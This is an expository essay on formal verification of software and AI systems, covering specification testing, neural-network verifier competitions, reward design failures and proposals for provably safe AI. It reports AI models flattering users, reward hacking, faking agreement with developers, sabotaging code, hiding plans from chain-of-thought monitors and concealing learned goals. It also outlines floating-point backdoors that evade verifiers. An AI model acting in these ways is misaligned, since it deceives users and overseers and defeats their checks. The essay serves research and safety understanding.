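The most developed way to find mistakes in a specification is to run it. Verus specifications are logical statements that a computer can't normally execute, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a tool that turns them into ordinary Rust code. They tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs, and on right and wrong answers. Some of their cases came from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed faults that the official tests missed, and the measured success rate fell steadily as the researchers added tests. Passing a few tests is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the problem.

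Mutation produces wrong answers automatically, by making small changes to right ones. Ye and colleagues use the task of removing the element at a given position from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and position 2, again counting from 0, the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Their specification has three requirements, and each of these altered answers violates exactly one:

| Altered answer | Requirement it violates |
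|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | The result is one element shorter than the input |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | Elements before the position stay the same |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | Elements after the position move one place to the left |

If a model left out the requirement about length, its specification would accept [1, 2, 4], and the test would reveal which requirement was missing. Programmers can mutate the program instead. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand. They switched off IronFleet's check for repeated requests, and the verifier still accepted the code. Mutation finds only the gaps that small changes happen to expose, but it doesn't require an expert to think of each case.

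A third method is to have someone else state the requirement independently and compare the two versions. This worked for Fermat's theorem because Mathlib already had a statement of it. Asking another AI model to write or judge the specification takes less effort but is less reliable, since the models may share a misunderstanding. In the Verus study, a language model acting as judge missed 26 percent of the failures that tests caught. To check whether a formal model matches existing code, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running both on the same random inputs and comparing the results. This doesn't prove them equivalent, but it would have a good chance of exposing a textbook Raft specification that ignored etcd's code.

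Even the people who build these tools still need human review. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic and several partners, proves cryptographically which language model produced a given reply. It exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and its developers don't promise that all three agree. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that someone has to read the Lean statements by hand, and that the developers supply an interactive viewer to help.

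Reviewers at least have far less to read in a specification than in a proof. In VERINA, the median specification is four lines long and the longest is 62. But reviewers can miss flaws even in a specification. Experts labelled one Dafny specification "strong" even though it accepted an empty result. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software described as verified by perhaps a thousand. People trusted CompCert and seL4 partly because specialists had reviewed them and built on them for years, and there are too few specialists to do this for everything. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proofs, warn that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security.

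A sensible approach is to have the computer find doubtful examples and people judge them. Someone who can't read a formal definition of MaxCorrect can still answer "For the list [5, 3, 7], this specification accepts 0. Is that right?" This works less well for mistakes about the outside world. If a specification for MCAS takes the aircraft's true angle of attack as its input, none of the examples will include a sensor that reads 21 degrees too high.

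## Does the distinction hold for trained neural networks?

The distinction only partly holds for trained neural networks. A flawed training objective is a design failure and a mistake in the training code is an implementation failure, much as in other software. But a network can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective, and that failure is harder to classify.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its developers write an objective, which is a formula for scoring the network's outputs, and choose the data for training. A training program then changes the weights a little at a time to improve the score. If f_θ is the network with weights θ, and D is the training data, the program looks for:

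weights θ that make score(f_θ, D) high

A programmer writing a sorting routine chooses what each line does, and a proof can follow the same reasoning, but nobody chooses what each weight in a trained network does. Training resembles compiling an objective into a program, except that no theorem like CompCert's guarantees that the result meets the objective. A high score shows only that the network did well on the data used to score it, so it is the same kind of evidence as passing a test.

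### Local robustness

Researchers can still prove theorems about a network once training has fixed its weights. The most common is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer. Suppose a network classifies images by giving each class i a score f_i(x) and choosing the class with the highest score. Take an image x* that the network puts in class c, and let ε be the most that any pixel may change. Under the definition that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give in *No Soundness in the Real World*, the theorem for this image reads:

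for every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x* by at most ε, and every class i, f_c(x) ≥ f_i(x)

A verifier can prove this by calculating ranges. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 0.5 and 0.3, and ε is 0.1. The first pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. If the score for class c exceeds the score for the only other class by twice the first pixel's brightness minus the second's, the difference is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, so no allowed change can alter the answer.

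In a network with many layers, the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything, because this simple method treats every quantity as if it varied independently. If x is between 0 and 1, for example, the method gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Better verifiers track how quantities depend on one another. When they can't settle a whole set of images, they split it into smaller sets.

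Local robustness is a weak specification. A network that labels every image "cat" satisfies it, just as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order". The theorem also covers only images very close to x*, so it guarantees nothing about the next photograph a camera takes, or about the same street in fog.

A proof that a network recognises pedestrians would be much more useful, but stating the theorem requires a mathematical definition of which images show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. A proof about a hand-written program would need the same definition, so the difficulty comes from the task. Developers usually have a set of labelled images instead, which gives the right answers only for those images.

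Engineers can avoid part of this problem by specifying the whole system. They might require a car with automatic emergency braking to keep a minimum distance from every object, and then work out what the neural network that processes its camera images has to get right. Confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian may not matter if the car brakes for both. But proving that the car meets the requirement also takes a model of the road and everyone on it.

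### How large are the networks?

People who build verifiers for neural networks compare them in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. These are its results on five sets of problems:

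| Networks | Parameters in each | Properties | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for questions to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

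VGG-16 is by far the largest, but some of its 18 properties allow a change to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify for their size. The networks in the transformer problems have only two or three layers and a simpler substitute for one standard component, and they classify only about 60 percent of images correctly. DeepMind's language model Gopher has 280 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as VGG-16.

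The collision-avoidance networks have an unusually good specification. Each takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and recommends a turn, and engineers have written ten properties that the recommendations should satisfy. Because each network has so few inputs, the properties can cover whole ranges of situations instead of only inputs close to one example.

The chatbot filters have a less satisfactory specification. One filter is meant to recognise when a user asks, in any wording, whether they are talking to a machine. Researchers generated many rewordings of each question, and a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each rewording into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The property covers every point in the smallest box that contains all the rewordings. The verification does not cover Sentence-BERT, and a new rewording may fall outside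 the box. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 violations may be harmless.

Even for networks trained to be easy to verify, the share of images proved robust can be well below the share classified correctly. One such network correctly classified 83.54 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove the correct answer robust for only 66.04 percent of the test images, even though each colour value could change by no more than 2 steps out of 255. A wider version classified 85.37 percent correctly, but the share proved robust fell to 60.28 percent.

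The verifiers are also part of the trusted computing base, and most do not produce a proof that a small kernel could check. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool made 955 of these errors, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug. α,β-CROWN made one error, on a set of problems its developers designed to expose unsound verifiers.

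Other errors may have gone unnoticed. ACT, which came tenth in the main track, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The organisers accept such a claim unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers of these problems had already removed the images for which they could find one. So the results can't show whether ACT was better than the winner on these problems or wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that others can check.

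Work on language models has produced weaker or narrower guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The tests examined whether small changes to the numbers that represent a text can change the next word. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54 percent of samples at one size of change, but some certificates were wrong. Raising the factor to 2 removed the known errors and reduced the certified share to 40 percent. These results are useful evidence, but a safety factor that worked in 150 GPT-2 tests could still fail in others.

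*BEAVER* (2025) gives a guarantee about a narrower question, how likely a model is to respond acceptably to one particular prompt, and each new prompt needs a new calculation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the verifier explores these responses piece by piece. Suppose the acceptable responses it has found so far have a total probability of 70 percent and the unacceptable ones 5 percent. The true probability of an acceptable response must then be between 70 and 95 percent, and further exploration can only narrow that range.

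### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and inputs as exact real numbers. Computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round each result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. The 64-bit format has more digits and gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1 even in the 32-bit format.

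Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding to break robustness claims for networks that classify small images. Their method has three steps:

1. Adjust the brightness of an image until the verifier only just accepts that the network is robust for it.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different answer.
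3. Make random changes of up to two ten-millionths of the brightness range until the running network gives a different answer.

The last image is within the permitted distance of the first, so the verifier had wrongly ruled it out. PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, can carry out the same calculation in several ways that round differently, so Jia and Rinard had to search for separate images for each.

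These failures occur on inputs where the network's highest class scores are nearly tied. A developer worried only about accidents could ask for a proof that the score for class c exceeds every other score by more than any plausible rounding error.

A margin helps less against someone who designs the network to exploit rounding. Szász and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons that perform a calculation like 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The result depends on the computer's number format, and the network uses this difference to switch to wrong answers in one format. One such network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed a backdoor of this kind.

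Another network by Szász and colleagues has a backdoor that detects the order in which a computer adds numbers. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, the network got 0.11 percent of images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 percent in batches of ten. Every verifier caught this backdoor. They all missed a harder version, but its trigger did not activate in any of the eight computing environments that the researchers tried.

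Under the repair rule, these are implementation failures. The requirement that small changes not alter the answer was right, but the proof covered a function over real numbers, which is not what the computer ran. Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves the problem. They suggest fixing the exact order and precision of every calculation and verifying that version, which would rule out much convenient hardware and software. Integer arithmetic is another possibility, because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

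The competition's organisers have had to decide which arithmetic to use when judging counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both be marked correct. In 2026, they required the input to obey the limits exactly and recalculated every output with one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it got the points, but tools that had claimed a proof were not penalised.

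### A flawed objective

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, reinforce their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes these changes in behaviour mainly to the training objective.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

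An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, so changing the weights alone is enough to make training favour flattery.

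This was a design failure because the training rewarded the wrong thing, and would have done so even if the training program had no bugs. Validation also failed. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and users in a small trial liked it, but no test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same user approval that had helped to cause it.

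OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes in ordinary language how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Someone who treats the Model Spec as the specification could call the reward a faulty implementation of it. As with the infusion pump and its compiler, the classification depends on which specification people mean.

### A mistake in the training code

A programmer can also make a mistake while implementing a sound design. If someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, training would teach the model to produce the kind of output people had rated worst. This would be an implementation failure because the specified objective would still be right.

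A less obvious mistake affected several of Anthropic's models. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of bad intentions and try not to score it during training, because a model that loses reward for revealing a bad plan might learn to hide the plan instead of dropping it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's own reports of scoring it by accident. A technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error of the same kind affected far fewer of Opus 4.6's training episodes.

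OpenAI has also reported that it accidentally scored chains of thought. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Training code is ordinary software, so engineers could write a specification that excludes this mistake. Let c and c′ be any two chains of thought that end in the same answer a. The reward should not depend on which one the model wrote:

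for all c, c′ and a, reward(c, a) = reward(c′, a)

An attempt to prove this about the faulty code would have failed. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argues more generally that companies need processes to make sure training goes as planned, especially as AI systems do more of the work with less human oversight. Writing such a proof could be one of these processes.

Such a proof would still be about the training program and would leave open what the network learns. Repairs are also harder. When the pump's makers fix a compiler, they only have to rebuild the software, but fixing the training code doesn't change a model already trained with it. The developer has to retrain the model or accept the effects.

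### A correct objective and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that learn an unintended goal even though their objective is correct. In one case, an agent in a simulated landscape earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one episode to the next. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it too and lost more and more reward, although it could observe each loss.

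"Visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other bot" produce the same behaviour as long as the other bot is an expert. Two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, can therefore score equally well in training and still behave differently afterwards:

score(f_θ₁, D_train) ≈ score(f_θ₂, D_train), but score(f_θ₁, D_test) is much higher than score(f_θ₂, D_test)

When several functions score equally well in training, the one that training finds depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the weights, and on which functions are easiest for that type of network to learn.

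Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation only if two conditions hold in the new situation. The network must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training or better instructions would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal. When the researchers turned the agent's view of the landscape upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. They count that as a loss of ability because the agent no longer pursued anything coherent. The definition doesn't require the network to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

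In a second experiment, an agent collected apples for reward and lost reward if a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no reward. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained with the same reward on episodes of 100 steps, which included time without monsters, did not have this problem.

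Language models can make the same kind of mistake from examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher ten conversations in which the computer asks for the values of two variables and then evaluates an expression containing them. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to always ask a question first.

A more recent experiment combines a flawed objective with an unintended generalisation. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be cheated. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage, including of the study's own code. The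 cheating follows directly from the training, which rewarded it. The sabotage is harder to blame on the reward alone, because the model carried something it had learned from cheating into other situations. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests that closely resemble that training.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

AI researchers have their own terms for these gaps. In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote the first post on DeepMind's safety blog, according to the announcement *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. They distinguished three kinds of specification, which Analytics India Magazine summarises as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate them with a robot that has to move a mug:

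- The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug in reasonable time without breaking anything.
- The design specification is the formula the designer actually writes, which might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow.
- The revealed specification is what the robot does in use.

A difference between the ideal and the design specification is a design failure. One of Rudner and Toner's examples is a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants. Amazon wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired, most of whom were evidently men. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

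A difference between the design and revealed specifications is roughly an implementation failure. The safety engineer Rob Alexander pointed out in *AI and safety* (2018) that such differences also occur outside machine learning, and even outside software, and that machine learning only provides new ways to produce them. The term "revealed specification" is slightly misleading, because it refers to behaviour observed afterwards and not to a written requirement.

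Outer and inner alignment divide the problem in a similar way. Outer alignment means that the training objective captures what people want, and inner alignment means that the network's learned goal matches that objective. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a failure of outer alignment, while the agent following the wrong bot was a failure of inner alignment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur together, when a developer writes an imperfect objective and the AI then generalises badly from it.

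The two vocabularies don't match exactly. A reversed reward sign or a rounding error can make behaviour depart from the design specification, but neither is a failure of inner alignment, because neither involves a network learning the wrong goal from its training objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also separates two ways inner alignment can fail. In goal misgeneralisation, a network relies on what it learned in training in a situation where that no longer applies. In mesa-optimisation, training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective different from the training objective.

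### Is a wrongly learned goal an implementation failure?

The repair rule suggests that goal misgeneralisation is an implementation failure. We would like to prove that the sphere agent earns a high reward whichever bot accompanies it. The reward was right with both bots, so the experiment gives no reason to change what we want to prove, and the weights have to change instead. The remedy for the agent that hoarded shields also kept the same reward and made the training more varied. Shah and colleagues take much the same view, describing goal misgeneralisation as a kind of robustness failure that can happen even when the specification is correct.

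One could object that training data is part of the specification. Episodes of 25 steps contain very little about what to do once the monsters are gone, just as "the output is in order" contains nothing about missing numbers. On this view, the design was at fault, and lengthening the episodes fixed a gap in the specification. The objection is convincing for an image classifier, because only the labelled examples specify the right answers. It is less convincing for the shield-hoarding agent, because its reward formula already gave the right score in every situation, including those it rarely met.

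Someone could also blame the false assumption that the network would be used in situations like those in its training. The Ariane 5 explosion had a similar cause, but engineers had shown that its navigation software was safe on Ariane 4. Nobody had proved anything about the sphere agent, even for situations where it was with an expert.

The best argument for a separate category is that the usual remedies can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an AI system that plans with one learned model that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. If the predictions are poor in a new situation, the system acts incompetently, and better predictions help. But if the scores are wrong, better predictions make the system more effective at reaching the wrong result. In the sphere experiment, the agent earned less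 reward by following the wrong bot than it would have by standing still.

A wrongly learned goal may also be harder to find by testing than an ordinary bug, because the network may behave well in tests to keep the goal from being detected. *The Veto Variable* warns that a network may conceal that it has its own objective.

Neither point is unique to neural networks. MCAS was dangerous because it moved the tailplane so effectively, and a programmer can plant a backdoor that stays inactive during tests. But a planted backdoor is deliberate, whereas training could produce a network that conceals its goal without anyone intending it. A developer who finds a reversed sign can correct one line and train again with some confidence, but a wrongly learned goal has no such line to correct, and the developer may not know which new training situations would be enough to fix it.

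It therefore seems best to count goal misgeneralisation as implementation risk when a written objective covers the situation in which it occurs, because the network has then violated a stated requirement. It also seems best to record it separately from coding errors, so that developers remember that checking the training code won't prevent a repeat.

For language models, there is often no such objective. Shah and colleagues include among their examples InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless but gave informative answers even when they were harmful. If the people who rated its answers during training would have approved of those answers, the objective was flawed, but if the raters would have marked them down, the model learned the wrong goal. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so classifying the failure requires finding out what the raters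 would have said.

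## Can the safety of an AI system be stated as a theorem about the world?

A developer can state an AI system's safety as a theorem, but the theorem is about a mathematical description of the world and applies to the real world only as far as that description is accurate. Theorems about a network's weights, such as local robustness, cover the network's outputs but not their consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to prove claims about those consequences. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world accurately enough to rule out the most serious dangers. The British research programme built on the idea now concentrates on cybersecurity, where the description is much simpler.

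### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system chooses the hourly doses for an infusion pump. Let c be the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood, in milligrams per litre, and let u be the amount by which the next dose raises it. If patients retain between 60 and 80 percent of the drug from one hour to the next, the world model is:

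next c = k × c + u, where k can be any number from 0.6 to 0.8

The safety specification requires that c never exceed 10. To make this provable, engineers put a simple program between the AI and the pump that blocks any dose with u greater than 2. If c is at most 10 now, then an hour later it is at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. So if c starts at or below 10, it stays there throughout the treatment.

The proof holds whatever doses the AI recommends, so nobody has to understand its weights. This is a large part of the proposal's appeal. Dalrymple and colleagues accept an AI built by any method, even one that nobody can interpret, as long as the verifier and the world model can establish that its outputs are safe.

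The method also allows k to be a range instead of a single value. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach especially for people, whose behaviour no model predicts well. The model lists everything a person might do, and the verifier has to prove safety for all of it. A wider range is more likely to include the true value, but it restricts the system more. If k could be as high as 0.95, the program would have to block any dose above 0.5.

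In the general definition, a policy π chooses the system's actions. A world model m gives, for each state of the world and each action, a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each policy and world model, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. If ψ is the probability that nothing unacceptable happens, and δ is the risk that people will tolerate, the theorem reads:

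ψ(π, m) ≥ 1 − δ

When a verifier cannot prove that a system will never reach an unsafe state, it can still prove an upper limit on the probability. One method is to find a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no greater than the starting score, so if the score starts at 0.001, the probability is at most one in a thousand.

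Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved to agree with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels give a strong guarantee, and ordinary testing ranks well below them.

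### Where the risks enter

Design risk and implementation risk can enter through any of the three parts, as the dosing system shows:

| Part | Design risk | Implementation risk |
|---|---|---|
| World model | It leaves out patients with failing kidneys | The program that calculates c from blood tests uses the wrong units |
| Safety specification | A concentration of 10 is toxic for children | A neural network that decides which patients are children gets one wrong |
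| Verifier | Engineers ask it for a guarantee over one day, but the treatment lasts a month | A soundness bug lets it accept a false proof, or the hospital runs a different version of the software |

Suppose a patient with failing kidneys retains 90 percent of the drug each hour. Starting from 10, a dose of 2 raises the concentration to 11, and repeated doses push it towards 20. The theorem is still true, because it covers only patients who retain 80 percent or less. The makers can't change the patient's kidneys to fit the model, so they have to prove a different theorem. Under the repair rule, this is therefore a design failure.

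### How much can the model be wrong?

One objection to the whole approach is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer first that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least:

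(1 − ε)^n

If the chance of an error is one in a thousand each hour, the guarantee is 97.6 percent for a day but only about 0.02 percent for a year. If the chance is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.1 percent for a year. The formula is useful, but someone has to find the value of ε by some means other than proof.

A model's error rate may also be far higher on actions an AI has searched for than on ordinary actions. Suppose the model wrongly approves one plan in a thousand. An AI that picks approved plans at random will seldom pick a bad one. But if it compares a thousand plans and picks the one with the best predicted result, it will favour plans whose benefits the model overstates. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the thousand was wrongly approved, and that plan may well look the best. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect in specifications, where a measure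 that tracks harm well in normal situations can fail once a system optimises for it.

Their second answer is that the most worrying AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it approves. The AI's predictions may also be encoded in weights that nobody can inspect.

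They add that every strategy for AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and seL4's developers see the same advantage in listing their assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds would still rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. In this view, the proposal only moves the difficulty, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world.

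Engineers can also check the model while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for observations that the model rules out and switching to a simpler backup if one appears. If a patient's concentration rose above 10, the pump could stop and alert a nurse. This is a good safeguard when harm builds up slowly, but it comes too late when the first sign of an error is the harm itself.

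### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, who also contributed to the 2024 proposal, had made a more ambitious case. They argue that proof is the only path to safe control of AI systems more capable than people. Their plan has three stages:

1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI systems turn these into proof-carrying code, meaning a program that comes with a proof that it meets a specification.
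3. A worldwide industry standard requires powerful hardware to check the proof and refuse to run any program without one.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. In their plan, the design software would produce only what had been proved safe for humans, data centres would run only certified programs, and DNA machines and drones would operate only with proofs of their own. An attacker would have to get past all of these safeguards.

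They rely on proof because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood. People would not have to find or understand the proof. They would only have to understand the specification and the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. The claim about falsehoods is correct for mathematical proof, but a checker is a program that can have soundness bugs, like those in Lean, and a superintelligent system would be better than people at finding them.

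Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the programs that carry proofs to be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. They hope AI will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts such code could compete with machine learning at what it does best, and expects some risky uses of networks to remain.

Some of their suggestions are much more modest, such as computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, AI chips that stop working if a regulator stops sending them digital tokens, and chips that work only in permitted places. A theorem about a chip of this last kind would have to assume that its measured position is correct, which is the same sensor problem as with the infusion pump. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this, and list reliable sensors and ways to detect tampering among the problems still to solve.

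### What theorem would make a DNA machine safe?

DNA synthesis machines produce DNA with whatever sequence of the letters A, C, G and T a customer orders. Taken literally, a proof that such a machine is safe for humans needs a theorem like this one:

for every sequence s that the machine makes, and every way w of using it, P(serious harm from s used in way w) ≤ δ

To prove such a theorem, someone would have to write down, as axioms, what each DNA sequence does inside a cell, how the result affects people of every age and state of health, and whether it can spread between them. The axioms would also have to cover everything a customer might do with the DNA, such as inserting it into another organism.

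Biologists know only parts of this. Hatfield-Dodds says that meeting the requirement would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and estimates that roughly 40 percent of the RNA in humans is still unexplained. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe.

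A much weaker rule is provable today. Let L be a list of forbidden sequences. The theorem becomes:

for every sequence s that the machine makes, no stretch of s is on L

As a toy example, suppose GATT is on the list. The machine must refuse CCGATTAC, which contains GATT, but may make CCGACTAC, which differs by one letter. Engineers could strengthen the rule to exclude any stretch within one letter of an entry. The machine would then refuse both sequences, but also more orders that are harmless. Either version is a theorem about comparing strings of letters and is not much harder to prove than the theorem about sorting. A machine that refuses every order satisfies both versions, so the specification must also require the machine to accept legitimate orders.

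This proof assumes that the hardware makes the sequence the software checked and that nobody has replaced the list. It contains no biology, so biologists still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, which is a matter of validation. The theorem guarantees nothing about a dangerous sequence they left off.

Engineers could reverse the rule and let the machine make only sequences on an approved list. That would also stop dangerous sequences that nobody has thought of, provided every approved sequence is harmless. But it would prevent most research on new sequences, which is a large part of what the machines are for.

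Dalrymple and colleagues include both kinds of theorem. In one example, an AI verifies that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit for any given sequence, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Elsewhere, they list machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the easy early targets. The objections from biology are convincing against the first example but hardly affect the second.

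### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of both proposals, and Omohundro answered it. Dickson's main point was that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody had ever proved a drone, a car or any other engineered machine physically safe. He argued that such proofs would be very valuable, so some should already exist if they were practical.

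One of Dickson's examples was the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to rule out certain faults in the software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cited an analysis that attributed roughly 20 percent of the risk to software, so perfect software would still have left about 80 percent of it.

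Dickson also argued that the data needed for a biological model would be as hard to get as the model itself. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell of about 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens at everyday energies, and that engineers have reliable models based on it. He also pointed out that a proof doesn't need a simulation. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness q, with no friction, has constant energy E:

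E = ½mv² + ½qx²

Here v is the weight's speed and x its distance from the resting point. Since ½mv² is never negative, x can never exceed √(2E/q). We therefore know, without calculating the weight's path, that with an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre it always stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point.

This is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation, and the proof about drug doses works the same way. But it depends on finding a quantity that stays within bounds. Nobody knows of one that would show whether a new virus is harmless, and knowing the laws of physics doesn't provide one. Another critic made the same point about complex neural networks. Omohundro agreed that an intelligent system's behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still impose constraints and prove that the system stays within them.

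Omohundro also said that he was mainly concerned with protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. That aim is more achievable, for a reason raised in the same debate. Proving that a server resists attack requires a theorem about one program and every input it could receive, whereas proving that a program never harms anything else requires a description of everything else, including undiscovered bugs in other people's software.

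For physical structures, Omohundro suggested proving that a design follows established engineering rules, as bridge builders already try to do. The history of bridges partly supports him. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 percent a decade. But the rules are written for designers who want the bridge to stand. One critic replied that someone who wanted a bridge to fall could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice might not withstand powerful adversaries.

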